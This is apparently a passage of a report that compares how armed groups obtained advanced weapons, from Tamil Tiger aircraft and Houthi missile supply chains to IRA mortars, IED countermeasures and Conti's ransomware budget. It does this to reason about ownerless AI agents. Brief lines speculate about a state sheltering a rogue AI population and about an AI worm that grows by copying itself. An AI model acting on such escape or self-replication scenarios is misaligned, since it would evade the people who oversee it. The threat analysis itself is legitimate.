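The Tigers' three Zlin light trainers were not advanced technology. A lawful company had designed them for civilian flying, and they were slower than many fighters of around 1930. Owning aircraft was very unusual for a non-state group, and using them took skill and nerve, but the Tigers had adapted a dual-use product, as Islamic State later did with quadcopters.

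The Tigers never had jets, though they could have afforded a few second-hand combat aircraft even if their income was half the lower Jane's estimate. For comparison, the government raised the air force's budget to 19 billion rupees, or about $170 million a year, after the Anuradhapura raid. Sri Lanka could not build jets either, and flew Israeli Kfirs and MiG-27s from Ukraine. But a government can sign a contract, send its pilots abroad to train and order spare parts for decades. A jet also needs a long runway and a large ground crew, and the government controlled the airspace over both.

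The Tigers had trouble buying even smaller weapons when the seller had to be a state or someone close to one. EagleSpeak (2007) quotes a Jane's account of Tiger agents discussing a price of $900,000 to $937,000 for ten modern Russian anti-aircraft missiles, 500 rifles and training. The Tigers could easily have paid, but the seller was an undercover American agent.

The Tigers also tried to buy or build small submarines. In January 2009 soldiers found a workshop with four underwater craft, three of them pedal-driven. The fourth, an armoured vessel about ten metres long, may have been close to working, but it would still have been far less capable than a naval submarine. Povlock thinks only the army's final offensive stopped the Sea Tigers from getting a working submersible.

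The Tigers also could not buy legal protection for their ships. Ships carrying cement could fly the flags of states with lax registries, but the warehouse ships sailed without a flag. When their crews fired on approaching patrol ships, Sri Lanka's navy could claim self-defence and sink the warehouse ships thousands of kilometres from the island.

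## Advanced weapons supplied by states

The Tamil Tigers failed to buy modern Russian anti-aircraft missiles, but governments have given similar weapons to other groups they wanted to arm. Such cases support the common claim that armed groups got their most advanced weapons from states.

Non-state groups get state weapons in three main ways. A government gives them finished weapons, they capture weapons from an army, or a government supplies designs, parts and instructors so that they can assemble the weapons themselves. The third way resembles licensed production, in which one country's factories build another country's weapon under contract, except that there is no lawful contract and the parts have to be smuggled.

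The claim that non-state groups get their advanced weapons from states is more informative if it means that a group could not have had the weapon unless a state gave it away or lost control of it. The claim would be almost trivial if it covered every weapon first designed in a government laboratory. Under the narrower definition, Aum Shinrikyo's homemade sarin and Islamic State's armed quadcopters are exceptions. However, neither was close to the most advanced military technology, so guided missiles are a better test.

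### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

In 1986 the United States began sending Stinger missiles to the mujahideen, the Afghan rebels who had been fighting Soviet forces since 1979. Stingers are heat-seeking missiles that one soldier can fire at an aircraft from the shoulder, and American troops had first received them only about five years earlier. That September, rebels trained in Pakistan used their first Stingers to shoot down three Soviet helicopters near Jalalabad.

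American officials had argued for years about whether to supply Stingers. The CIA preferred to buy Soviet-designed weapons from countries such as Egypt and China, because those were hard to trace to the United States, while a Stinger would reveal American involvement. Military planners also worried about losing control of the technology.

Historians still disagree about how much the Stinger missiles achieved. An American army study credited them with shooting down 269 aircraft in about 340 firings, but it relied heavily on the rebels' own accounts. Soviet crews began to fly higher and more often at night, which made their attacks less accurate even when no missile hit them. Soviet leaders were already looking for a way out of the war, so the Stingers probably did not cause the withdrawal.

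The Afghan mujahideen had an up-to-date weapon within months of being given Stinger missiles, but their own technical ability barely changed. They could fire, hide or sell the missiles, but they could not make them. After the Soviet army left in 1989, the CIA spent years buying Stingers back, reportedly for $80,000 to $150,000 each, well above their original price. A few had reached Iran as early as 1987, and by one estimate about 600 were still missing in 1996.

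### Hezbollah's guided missiles

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, formed in the early 1980s with the help of instructors from Iran's Revolutionary Guards. On 14 July 2006, two days into a war with Israel, it hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* off Beirut with a radar-guided missile. The missile, an Iranian version of a Chinese design, killed four sailors. The crew had not activated the ship's defences against such missiles because nobody had warned them that Hezbollah might have one.

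Israeli officials said that Iranian personnel had helped to fire the missile, which Iran denied. Israel also accused the Lebanese army of passing on radar data, and bombed coastal radar stations. Whether or not these accusations were true, a missile like this is of little use without a trained crew and information about where the target is.

Hezbollah got its best anti-tank missiles from Syria, which had bought them from Russia. It hit dozens of Israeli tanks with them in 2006. A group can therefore obtain a state's weapons even if that state never chose to arm it.

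Israeli aircraft later made finished missiles harder to deliver by repeatedly bombing shipments passing through Syria. According to Israel, Iran responded by sending kits that could turn the unguided rockets already in Lebanon into accurate ones. The Houthis have taken this kind of local assembly much further.

### How the Houthis built up their arsenal

When the Houthis seized Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to the Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study based on about 150 interviews and a database of seized shipments. Taking the capital also gave them the army's stocks, including Soviet-era and North Korean Scud ballistic missiles. They had probably used up the longer-range missiles by mid-2017. From about 2018 they relied on Iranian-designed weapons, which increasingly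 arrived as parts.

By late 2025 the Houthis had launched at least 1,800 missile and drone strikes, some at targets more than 2,000 kilometres away. They had also shot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, worth more than $750 million in total. Their attacks on shipping cut traffic through the Suez Canal by 70%, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). In September 2026 a rapid advance gave them control of the Bab el-Mandeb strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia to a big regional threat* (2026).

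### Which parts came from abroad

UN investigators reported the move to local assembly as early as 2019, according to EconoTimes' *Arms Seizure Data Point to Houthi Shift Toward Local Weapons Assembly*. They found that weapons had often arrived complete or partly built in 2015 and 2016, but by 2018 imports were more often valuable parts for weapons that the Houthis put together in Yemen. Investigators could identify the locally assembled weapons partly because the workmanship was worse than Iran's.

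The Century Foundation's database covers about 140 seizures. Components and raw materials accounted for about 35% of recorded seizures in 2020, when most were for landmines, and more than 80% of the items seized in 2024 and 2025. Iran was the largest identified source between 2015 and 2018, with 37.5% of items, while China supplied 5%. Between 2021 and 2025, China supplied 35% and Iran 21%.

These percentages overstate how far the Houthis have moved away from Iran. They are based on the number of items, so a crate of ordinary electronics can count as much as a set of missile parts that only Iran supplies. They also depend on where officials search. After air strikes damaged the Houthi-held port of Hodeidah, ships diverted to government-held Aden. The UN panel counted 265 vessels at Aden in the first half of 2025, up from 187 a year earlier, and customs officers there found Chinese goods that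 would otherwise have gone straight to the Houthis.

The seizure figures include very few of the most important parts. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but their opponents have captured only five motors for them during the war, all in one shipment in January 2024. If just 200 of the missiles fired had smuggled motors, patrols caught about 2% of the motors smuggled in.

In June 2025 Yemeni forces stopped a dhow, a traditional sailing vessel, carrying about 750 tonnes of weapons and parts. It held complete anti-ship missiles, guidance equipment for other types of missile and, according to CENTCOM's *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis*, manuals in Farsi. The Yemeni forces say the crew admitted to twelve earlier trips in 18 months. If so, one of the boat's 13 voyages (8%) was intercepted, whereas the American task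 force disrupted 21% of known drug-submarine trips. The 8% figure comes from only one boat, and the captors had an interest in making the trade look large.

The parts are better evidence of the missiles' origin than the percentages. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone components seized in 2024 and 2025. They belonged to at least ten types of missile, according to The National (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech* reports that some missiles came as kits with assembly instructions, and that the labels used Iranian names for the missiles rather than the Houthis' own. This suggests that the Houthis did not design them.

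The table summarises the division of work. It combines the Century Foundation's findings with an earlier UN report, quoted by Trends MENA, on drones and short-range rockets.

| Weapon | Done in Yemen | From abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Manufacture and assembly | Raw materials and some parts |
| Long-range drones | Some parts and most assembly | Iranian designs; engines and electronics from many countries |
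| Cruise and ballistic missiles | Bodies, fuel, explosives and assembly | Designs, guidance and motors, mainly from Iran |

In October 2026 Conflict Armament Research identified seven components of an advanced medium-range ballistic missile among goods seized at Aden. The shipping documents listed a Chinese supplier, but this does not rule out Iranian involvement. The Houthis may have found the supplier themselves, or Iran may have placed the order for them.

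### What sponsors give besides weapons

Hezbollah advisers began working with the Houthis around 2006, years before Iran sent them any missiles. Houthi fighters later trained in Lebanon, Iran and Syria, while Iranian and Lebanese instructors travelled to Yemen. A sponsor can send experts to work beside a group's own people for years, which gave the Houthis the kind of practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

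In 2024 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen also listed money and technical assistance to the Houthis from Iran, Hezbollah and Iraqi armed groups, as well as joint operations centres in Iraq and Lebanon. Target information matters most in attacks on ships, because ships move. The Middle East Institute's *The Houthis Backgrounder 2026* (2026) cites a Reuters report from January 2024 that Iranian and Hezbollah commanders were helping to direct the Houthis' attacks.

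The shelter a state provides can be worth as much as weapons. The mujahideen trained and rested in Pakistan, where Soviet ground forces did not pursue them. From 1983, India's foreign intelligence service trained and armed several Tamil groups, including the Tigers, in camps on Indian soil that the Sri Lankan army could not attack. Neither the mujahideen nor the Tamil groups could have secured such safe territory on their own at that stage of their wars.

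### What sponsors hold back

India wanted to pressure Sri Lanka's government and satisfy its own Tamil voters. It did not want an independent Tamil state, which might have encouraged separatists at home. It therefore gave mostly training and light weapons, and spread them among rival Tamil militant groups so that none became too strong. In 1987 it signed an agreement with Sri Lanka and sent troops to disarm the militants. The Tamil Tigers fought them, and more than 1,100 Indian soldiers died before the force left in 1990.

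A sponsor risks this kind of reversal, and retaliation if the victims trace the weapon back to it. Both risks grow with the power of the weapon. Iran has long denied arming the Houthis, and it gave Iraqi militias armour-piercing bombs, which were easier to disown than a missile. A government that sheltered a rogue AI population would also risk reversal and retaliation.

Iran has nevertheless shared more than this reasoning would suggest. Fabian Hinz, an analyst at Conflict Armament Research, says it has given the Houthis some of its most advanced technology, including a medium-range ballistic missile. The dhow seized in 2025 carried a type of anti-drone missile that Iran had unveiled only months before. However, no government is known to have given a non-state group a nuclear weapon. A group could use one without permission, and its sponsor might face retaliation.

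A state that supplies a group with weapons does not necessarily control how the group uses them. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, the Houthis waited a month before firing at Israel. An analysis from Marine Corps University treats the delay as a puzzle, given how much the Houthis owed to Iranian weapons. Analysts cited by the Middle East Institute suggest that Iran was keeping them in reserve, but the delay is equally consistent with the Houthis deciding for themselves to stay out for a while.

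### The A. Q. Khan network

Nuclear technology presents the strongest challenge to the claim about states. Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, also ran a smuggling network that sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. Libya also received a bomb design. In *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Smuggling Network*, MacCalman (2016) concludes that a non-state actor could procure and sell a "turnkey", or ready-to-use, nuclear weapons programme.

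Khan ran a government laboratory, and the Pakistani state protected him for most of his career, so he was not a non-state actor in the sense that a cartel or a cult is. In a thesis summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*, Christopher Clary traces Khan's business to the network Pakistan created in the 1970s and 1980s to buy parts for its own bomb. Investigators have debated whether Khan sold on the government's behalf or for personal profit. According to a report discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he did both, to varying degrees.

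Khan's customers were states too, with guarded sites, trained staff and decades of funding. His network offered them turnkey uranium enrichment, but they still struggled to make it work. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that Khan sold, without the network's help. Even with that help, Iran needed many years to make the machines work reliably. Libya bought a great deal of equipment but had not enriched a useful amount of uranium when it gave up its weapons program in December 2003.

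The case qualifies the claim, because a state's most dangerous technology got out through a private business that the state may not have fully directed. A hunted group might one day buy from such a business. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in Afghanistan in 2001, but al-Qaeda gained no weapon from the meeting.

### When support stops

The mujahideen's Stingers gradually lost their value as the batteries aged and nobody sent new ones. The Tamil Tigers did better after losing India's help because they bought weapons and captured others in raids, though they rarely got modern missiles this way. Hezbollah lost its overland supply route when Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its leader publicly admitted this within days.

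The war with Iran has put the Houthis' supplies under similar strain. In March 2026, according to the Stimson Center, the Iranian port that had shipped much of their arsenal, Bandar Abbas, was under sustained bombardment. Yemeni government forces intercepted three vessels in less than 20 days. The third had sailed from Bandar Abbas during the bombing and, as far as anyone knows, carried only copper wire and medicines.

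Eight months later the Houthis were still fighting. Air strikes had destroyed launchers, weapons factories and storage sites, but Gornall (2026) judges in *How much firepower do Yemen's Houthis still possess?* that the group had a large stockpile of drones and missiles able to reach targets across Saudi Arabia. A stockpile can last long after its supply line is cut, as the Tigers' did. Iranian help had not clearly ended either. In November 2026 Yemen's government was still telling Iran to stop arming the Houthis and withdraw its military experts, according to Arab News' *Stop arming Houthis, withdraw military experts, Yemen tells Iran* (2026).

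### Whether an assisted group can learn to produce alone

The Houthis can fairly be said to make a weapon independently if they could keep making it with parts from ordinary commercial suppliers after Iran stopped helping. Requiring them to make every part would be unfair, since few countries build a missile entirely from domestic parts.

The Houthis could probably build many of their drones without Iranian supplies, because most of the parts are dual-use goods. One shipment seized at Aden in August 2025 filled 44 containers and included precision machine tools and robotic welding equipment. Wolf-Christian Paes, a former member of the UN panel on Yemen, warns in Gornall (2026), *The supply chains and gaps in export controls*, that blocking only Iranian supplies might not end the threat.

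Iran still supplies the motors and guidance for the Houthis' ballistic missiles. Witnesses told the UN panel in 2024 that the Houthis could not develop and produce complex weapons without foreign support. An arms expert who examined the group's main missiles and drones for the Century Foundation found that each had an Iranian counterpart.

There are some signs of original work. Conflict Armament Research has found evidence of experiments with hydrogen power to extend the range of drones, and parts that may be for torpedoes able to wait for a target. It had not documented any other armed group with the torpedo technology. Nobody has shown that these experiments produced a working weapon, but they go beyond assembling kits, and no Afghan faction did anything similar with the Stinger.

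The form of the help probably explains much of this difference. The mujahideen received sealed missiles and learned to fire them. The Houthis received parts, machines and teachers, partly because a blockade had made complete missiles hard to deliver, so the blockade may have encouraged them to learn how to build some weapons themselves. They also had a large territory where they could practise and collect taxes. They control the telecommunications sector, and the UN panel estimates its revenue at about $92 million.

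The Houthis have begun to pass on what they learned. A man who had arranged travel for the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab told the UN panel that two Houthi engineers went to Somalia to teach the group to make bombs and adapt drones, and that nearly 400 Somalis travelled to Yemen for training. The engineers could teach these skills without Iran's help, but they would have needed a motor from Iran to supply al-Shabaab with a ballistic missile.

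## Measure and countermeasure in improvised bombs

The Houthis learned to assemble weapons that Iranian engineers had designed. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan made most of their own bombs, and had to keep changing them because the armies they fought found new ways to stop them.

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a bomb that a group builds itself or adapts from military ammunition. By some estimates, IEDs caused at least half of American troop deaths in both Iraq and Afghanistan. Bomb makers and the forces they target are in a countermeasure cycle, in which each side changes its methods in response to the other's last change. Drug traffickers and the navies hunting their submarines went through a similar cycle.

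A bomb can improve in absolute terms, by becoming more reliable or more powerful, or in relative terms, by becoming more likely to get past the defences now in use. Suppose that one bomb in ten kills somebody. The army then starts jamming the signals that set the bombs off, and the rate falls to one in fifty. The bomb-makers spend a year on a new trigger and raise the rate to one in twelve. Their new bomb is more advanced than the original but kills less often.

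### Jamming and disposal in Northern Ireland

The Provisional IRA, formed in 1969, fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland until its final ceasefire in 1997. RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a study of how armed groups cope with defensive technology, describes a "stepwise technology race" over the IRA's radio-controlled bombs. The British army first sent out signals meant to set the bombs off early, which was risky in a city. Later it jammed the bombers' signals. The IRA changed its signals, and the army adapted its jammers. The IRA also went back to older triggers that did not use radio, and some of its units took up sniping.

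The IRA often had to work without knowing what the army had done. During one period its bombs stopped going off and nobody in the group could find out why. It eventually solved the problem by trial and error, which took considerable time.

Bomb disposal teams could stop an attack even after the IRA had planted the bomb. The IRA tried to overstretch them by planting several bombs at once, gave them less warning, and attacked them. The authorities also tried to stop the IRA from getting explosives and their ingredients. When manufacturers changed the formula of Irish farm fertiliser, bombings reportedly fell, but the bomb-makers eventually found a way round the change.

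RAND sorts the responses of the groups it studied into four types: changing how they operate, changing their technology, moving to a less protected target, and attacking the defence directly. Only a change of technology might require a better device, and even then an older one may be enough. A group can therefore keep up with a defence for years without much technical progress.

Keeping up with British countermeasures also strained the IRA. It built larger bombs to overcome barriers around its targets, but these did more harm to people living nearby, including some whose support it wanted. In 1992 its bomb at a police forensic laboratory damaged several hundred homes. Brendan Hughes, a senior IRA member, said that British technology had brought the group close to a standstill. The strain was greatest in England, where the IRA worked in small, isolated cells, while in Northern Ireland it had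 enough people and supplies to cope.

### The mortar programme

By the 1970s, walls and barriers made it hard to get a bomb close to a police station or army base, so the IRA fired over them with home-made mortars. Weapons development had its own place in the organisation, with a Director of Engineering alongside the quartermaster general and director of intelligence.

In *The Provisional Irish Republican Army* (2016), Ackerman describes the development of the mortars as a complex engineering effort that lasted through almost all of the group's campaign. He attributes its success to tactical need, good organisational practices, and access to materials, expertise and places to work. The IRA could do some of this work in the Republic of Ireland, where the British army could not raid it.

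The Journal, an Irish news site, dates the series from the Mark 1 in 1972 to the Mark 17 in 1996, and says the weapons became more accurate and more lethal. On average, a new model appeared about every 17 months. In February 1985 the IRA fired several mortar bombs at a police station in Newry, and one hit a canteen, killing nine officers. In 1991 it fired three at Downing Street while the cabinet was meeting, but nobody died.

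This was an improvement in absolute terms, and it came from a standing team that kept building on its own earlier work. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, kept interrupting its specialists and changing their projects. *Killing Range*, a study of differences between IRA brigades, finds that brigades with more technical expertise killed fewer civilians and more of their intended targets with their bombs.

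The conflict as a whole became less deadly as the IRA's weapons improved. It killed nearly 500 people in 1972, when the mortar programme was just starting, and around 100 or fewer in most years of the 1980s. Those totals include killings by every side, and the IRA had political reasons to limit civilian deaths, so technology explains only part of the fall.

### Jammers and armour in Iraq

American troops had only a few short-range jammers when they entered Afghanistan in 2001. They reported fewer than two dozen IEDs there in 2002, according to extracts from a Washington Post series in Small Wars Journal, but a few already used radio triggers. By the end of that year the US Navy had developed a more capable jammer called Acorn.

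The insurgency after the 2003 invasion of Iraq produced far more bombs than these jammers could handle. In the first half of 2004, bombs killed more than 100 American soldiers, and attacks were approaching an average of 15 a day. Insurgents also adapted to American habits. According to HistoryNet, when convoys began to avoid dangerous roads, insurgents bombed the alternative routes, and they also exploited a rule about how far from a suspected bomb drivers should stop.

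The army bought a series of new jammers, and by 2008 the latest cost about $77,000 per vehicle, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2008). The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* reports that bombs set off by mobile phone gradually became rarer. Many insurgents had switched to triggers that did not depend on a radio signal. These triggers were often less advanced, but jammers had no effect on them.

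In a similar cycle, the army added armour to its vehicles and insurgents built larger bombs. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) describes the deadliest roadside bomb American troops had faced in Iraq, which exploded beneath a 26-ton armoured carrier in August 2005 and killed 14 marines and their interpreter.

American commanders later attributed nearly 200 deaths to roughly 1,500 of the armour-piercing bombs that Iran gave Iraqi militias, or about one death for every eight bombs. That is a much higher rate than for ordinary roadside bombs, and the militias got the improvement largely from Iran. The IRA had developed armour-piercing weapons without a state sponsor, but Iran's help made the process much quicker and easier.

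In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, or JIEDDO, to coordinate the American response. Congress gave it more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011. Its three tasks were to defeat the devices, train the troops, and attack the networks behind the bombs.

Attacking the networks was an attempt to escape the cycle. Atkinson (2007), in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, traces the idea to 2003, when officers talked of moving the effort "left of boom", meaning before anyone had built or planted a bomb. A jammer may lose its value when insurgents change triggers, but arresting a bomb-maker removes a person who knows how to make the change. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that JIEDDO came to spend only about half its money on armour, jamming and similar protection. Attacking the networks was difficult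 because there were so many groups. JIEDDO counted as many as 160 main ones using IEDs in Iraq alone.

### How often the bombs killed

Deaths per bomb are a better measure of relative improvement than total deaths, which also rise when insurgents plant more bombs. The figures for Iraq are rough. An average of 15 attacks a day throughout the first half of 2004 would make about 2,700 attacks, or at most 27 for each soldier killed. In October 2008 StrategyPage put the figure at nearly 40 bombs for each American killed. The two sources may count bombs differently, but the average bomb probably became at least a third less likely to kill an American.

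*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, gives a broader count. In Iraq between 2003 and 2009, about 1,200 IED attacks killed American soldiers, out of roughly 86,000 bombs that went off or that troops found first (1.4%). In Afghanistan between 2001 and 2010, it was 440 out of at least 21,000 (2%). JIEDDO's $18 billion works out at very roughly $170,000 for each bomb in the two counts, although the periods do not match exactly.

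British medical records show improvement in both the bombs and the treatment of casualties, with worse injuries apparently offsetting much of the medical progress. *From Northern Ireland to Afghanistan* (McGuire, Hepper and Harrison, 2018) compared 2,629 British military casualties of IEDs. The share who died fell only slightly in 40 years, from 18% in Northern Ireland and Iraq to 15% in Afghanistan. But doctors were saving people who would once have died. Among casualties whose worst injury rated three on a six-point scale, deaths fell from 13% in Northern Ireland to 1% in Afghanistan. Survivors in Afghanistan also had more injuries on average, four instead of about three.

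McGuire and colleagues warn against simple readings of such comparisons. Only 22% of the casualties in Northern Ireland were in vehicles, compared with 78% in Iraq, and the bombs were of different types. Their records also include only people injured by bombs, so they cannot show how many bombs failed.

Insurgents could kill many more people without a better bomb by attacking those who had no protection. Among bombings by unidentified attackers that killed at least one civilian, *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* reports an average of 19 civilian deaths per suicide bombing, seven per car bomb and two per roadside bomb.

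### A formula for escalation

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), writing in *Science*, proposed that the time between fatal attacks follows a simple curve:

τₙ = τ₁n^(−b)

Here τ₁ is the number of days between the first two fatal attacks, τₙ is the nth such interval, and b sets how quickly the intervals shrink. If τ₁ is 100 days and b is 0.7, the tenth interval is 100 × 10^(−0.7), or about 20 days. With this value of b, the interval falls by 38% each time n doubles. If b is zero, the pace stays the same, and if b is negative, attacks become less frequent.

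| Interval | b = 0 | b = 0.7 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 100 days | 62 days | 50 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 32 days | 20 days |
| Tenth | 100 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Fiftieth | 100 days | 6 days | 2 days |

The researchers fitted the curve to coalition deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, to suicide attacks by Hezbollah and by Pakistani militants, and to a worldwide database of terrorist attacks. In the Afghan data, a province's b was closely related to the time between its first two fatal attacks, so planners could in principle forecast later attacks after only those two. Brian Tivnan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Vermont's *When Blue King Fights Red Queen* that the method describes the general course of attacks two to fifty much better than the date of any one of them.

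Some of the relationship between b and the first interval may come from the method, because the starting point and slope of a fitted line tend to vary together. Critics also suggested that the relationship came from recording attacks only by the day. Johnson (2011) replies in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* that 14 of the 16 provinces had no more than two intervals as short as one day, and that removing them made no difference.

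The theory behind the formula is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is. The insurgents are the Red Queen and the army is the Blue King. In the theory, the frequency of fatal attacks is proportional to the insurgents' lead, R. If the army matched every gain at once, R would never grow and b would be zero. If R changes by independent random steps, its typical size grows with the square root of the number of steps, which gives a b of 0.5. A b of 0.7 implies that one gain tends to lead to another.

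On this account, b measures how fast the insurgents' lead grows, for whatever reason. But a purely random lead is as likely to favour the army as the insurgents, so the theory does not explain why attacks should usually speed up.

### Learning or growth

Johnson rejects press reports that the curve shows insurgents learning. Scientific American titled its article *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, and the University of Vermont compared the insurgents to surgeons and boatbuilders, who improve with experience. Johnson says the team chose the term "progress curve" to avoid implying that the insurgents had learned anything, because the intervals could also shrink if the insurgents recruited more fighters or the army made mistakes. American forces in Afghanistan also grew from fewer than 10,000 in 2002 to about 100,000 in 2010, which gave the insurgents many more targets.

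Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, think growth is the main reason the intervals between a group's attacks shrink. If one cell carries out an attack every 100 days and never improves, ten such cells will together carry out one every ten days on average. If attacks attract recruits who form new cells, the intervals will keep shrinking even though nobody has become more skilful.

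They tested this on 910 groups active between 1968 and 2008. The median wait until the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. They estimate the exponent at about 1, the value their model of steady recruitment predicts. The three medians alone imply a value closer to 0.5, so the estimate depends a good deal on the statistical method.

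Their stronger evidence is that attacks did not become deadlier with experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed 5.1. This does not rule out learning, since better defences could have cancelled out its effect, and some groups do not try to kill as many people as possible.

The growth explanation is hard to test in Afghanistan because, as Johnson points out, nobody has reliable counts of insurgents by province. Clauset and Gleditsch had size estimates for only some of their groups, and only to the nearest power of ten. A more basic objection, made in The Monkey Cage, is that the *Science* paper leaves out the roughly 98% of bombs that killed no American soldier. A fatal attack every 20 days could come from a few effective bombs or many ineffective ones, and the formula cannot distinguish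 between them. In Iraq, where there were dozens of bombs for each American death, the number of bombs seems to have mattered more than their quality.

The curve also describes only the early part of a campaign. With the values used above, the interval would shrink to one day by about the 720th attack, and few groups sustain anything close to that pace. *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks* finds that before a very deadly attack, intervals first shorten and then lengthen again.

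According to *Simple mathematical formula describes human struggles* (2013), a follow-up study that applied the formula to the IRA suggests that Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians at a march in January 1972, was the culmination of an escalation in IRA attacks rather than its trigger. But most of that year's killing came after Bloody Sunday, so the shootings may well have worsened the escalation.

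If growth is the better explanation, a group's pace depends on how quickly it can add people. Clauset and Gleditsch argue that terrorism can't be mass-produced because people have to plan each attack, and they expected the same of cyber-attacks unless AI advanced. The experiment with an AI-driven worm suggests that this limit is already weakening for software, because a program can add workers by copying itself.

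### Where the cycle led

After decades of this contest, the bomb-makers were still not close to state-level technology. The IRA developed mortars for 24 years, and its last ones did roughly what armies' mortars had done in the First World War, but less accurately. It got its most powerful explosive from Libya. It also tried hard to get anti-aircraft missiles, which would have threatened the helicopters the British army relied on, but had little success.

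A countermeasure gives a group a narrow problem to solve, and the quickest solution is often a simpler device or an easier target. An insurgent who gives up radio triggers because of jamming gets around that defence but learns nothing that would help to build a guided missile. Responding to countermeasures also takes skilled people away from more ambitious work, as it did when IRA engineers had to work out why their bombs were failing.

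The mortar programme comes closest to an exception, because each model built on the ones before it. But the designs seem to have advanced little once the programme ended. The Journal describes an attack years after the ceasefire with a weapon similar to the old Mark 16, most likely carried out by a dissident group called the New IRA.

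## Research and division of labour in ransomware groups

A ransomware group needs little more than computers and people who can use them, whereas the IRA's engineers needed explosives, workshops and somewhere to test their mortars. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers then offer to sell the key. Many groups also steal the files first and threaten to publish them, which gives even a victim with good backups a reason to pay.

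Among non-state groups, ransomware groups most resemble AI agents running without an owner. Their product is code, which costs almost nothing to copy. They collect their income in cryptocurrency, and members in different countries can work together without meeting. If a lack of factories and territory held other groups back, ransomware groups should have come much closer to the frontier of their field, which is set by the hacking units of the major states.

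Leaks have exposed the internal records of several of these groups, so the evidence is unusually good.

| Group | What leaked | Accounts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | Chats, in February 2022 | 450 | June 2020 to March 2022 |
| Black Basta | Chats, in February 2025 | 49 | September 2023 to September 2024 |
| LockBit | Database of its management panel, in May 2025 | 75 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
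| The Gentlemen | Some of its chats, in May 2026 | 9 | November 2025 to April 2026 |

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the groups' relative size, because most of LockBit's accounts belonged to outside partners, only part of the Gentlemen's records became public, and one person may use several accounts.

### How Conti ran its business

Conti was one of the three largest ransomware groups in 2020 and 2021. Its staff built and ran the software. Independent hackers, called affiliates, used it to carry out attacks on commission and usually kept most of the ransom. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti publicly sided with Russia, and a Ukrainian security researcher published more than 168,000 of the group's messages. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) uses these messages and public Bitcoin records to reconstruct Conti's staffing and finances.

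A manager known as Mango sent Conti's leader this monthly budget:

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Reverse engineers take other people's software apart to see how it works. They and the research team together received just under a quarter of the payroll, or about $430,000 a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021. If Conti kept 20% of that, the most common share that Gray and colleagues found, the two teams cost a little over 1% of its income. The true figure is probably higher, because Mango managed only part of Conti and programmers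 in the main team presumably did some development too. But it would have to be about eight times higher to reach 10% of income, a modest share for a software company.

Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of income and $31.2 million of costs, mostly salaries, to Conti. The income includes the affiliates' share, so subtracting the costs doesn't give Conti's profit. If affiliates had taken 80% of every ransom, Conti would have kept less than $16 million and lost money. The researchers think their figures are incomplete, which is consistent with the much larger total from Chainalysis.

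Conti recruited on ordinary job sites as well as criminal forums, and some of the people it hired did not know it was a criminal group. One recruiter told a developer that the firm tested big clients' security. Employees wondered why they had to be paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name their employer. Conti could advertise openly for jobs such as server maintenance because the work is much the same at a legitimate company, whereas Aum Shinrikyo could hardly have advertised for a nerve-agent chemist.

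In *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026) found a stable core of very active members, while less active ones kept appearing throughout the 20 months they studied. The typical account sent messages to only two others. In October 2021 a manager told members to move to a new chat server, and 139 copies of the instruction went out within four minutes, but some of the busiest members kept using the old server for a long time.

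In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) used machine learning to sort the chats into five topics, including business, technical matters and malware. In Ruellan's summary, only 4% of members had specialised discussions and the other 96% were "all-rounders". This casts some doubt on the picture of Conti as a firm full of specialists, but the finding is based on what people talked about. A programmer who discusses code, asks about a late salary and takes orders from a manager would count as an all-rounder while doing one job. The budget is better evidence of how Conti divided its work.

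### Black Basta's offices

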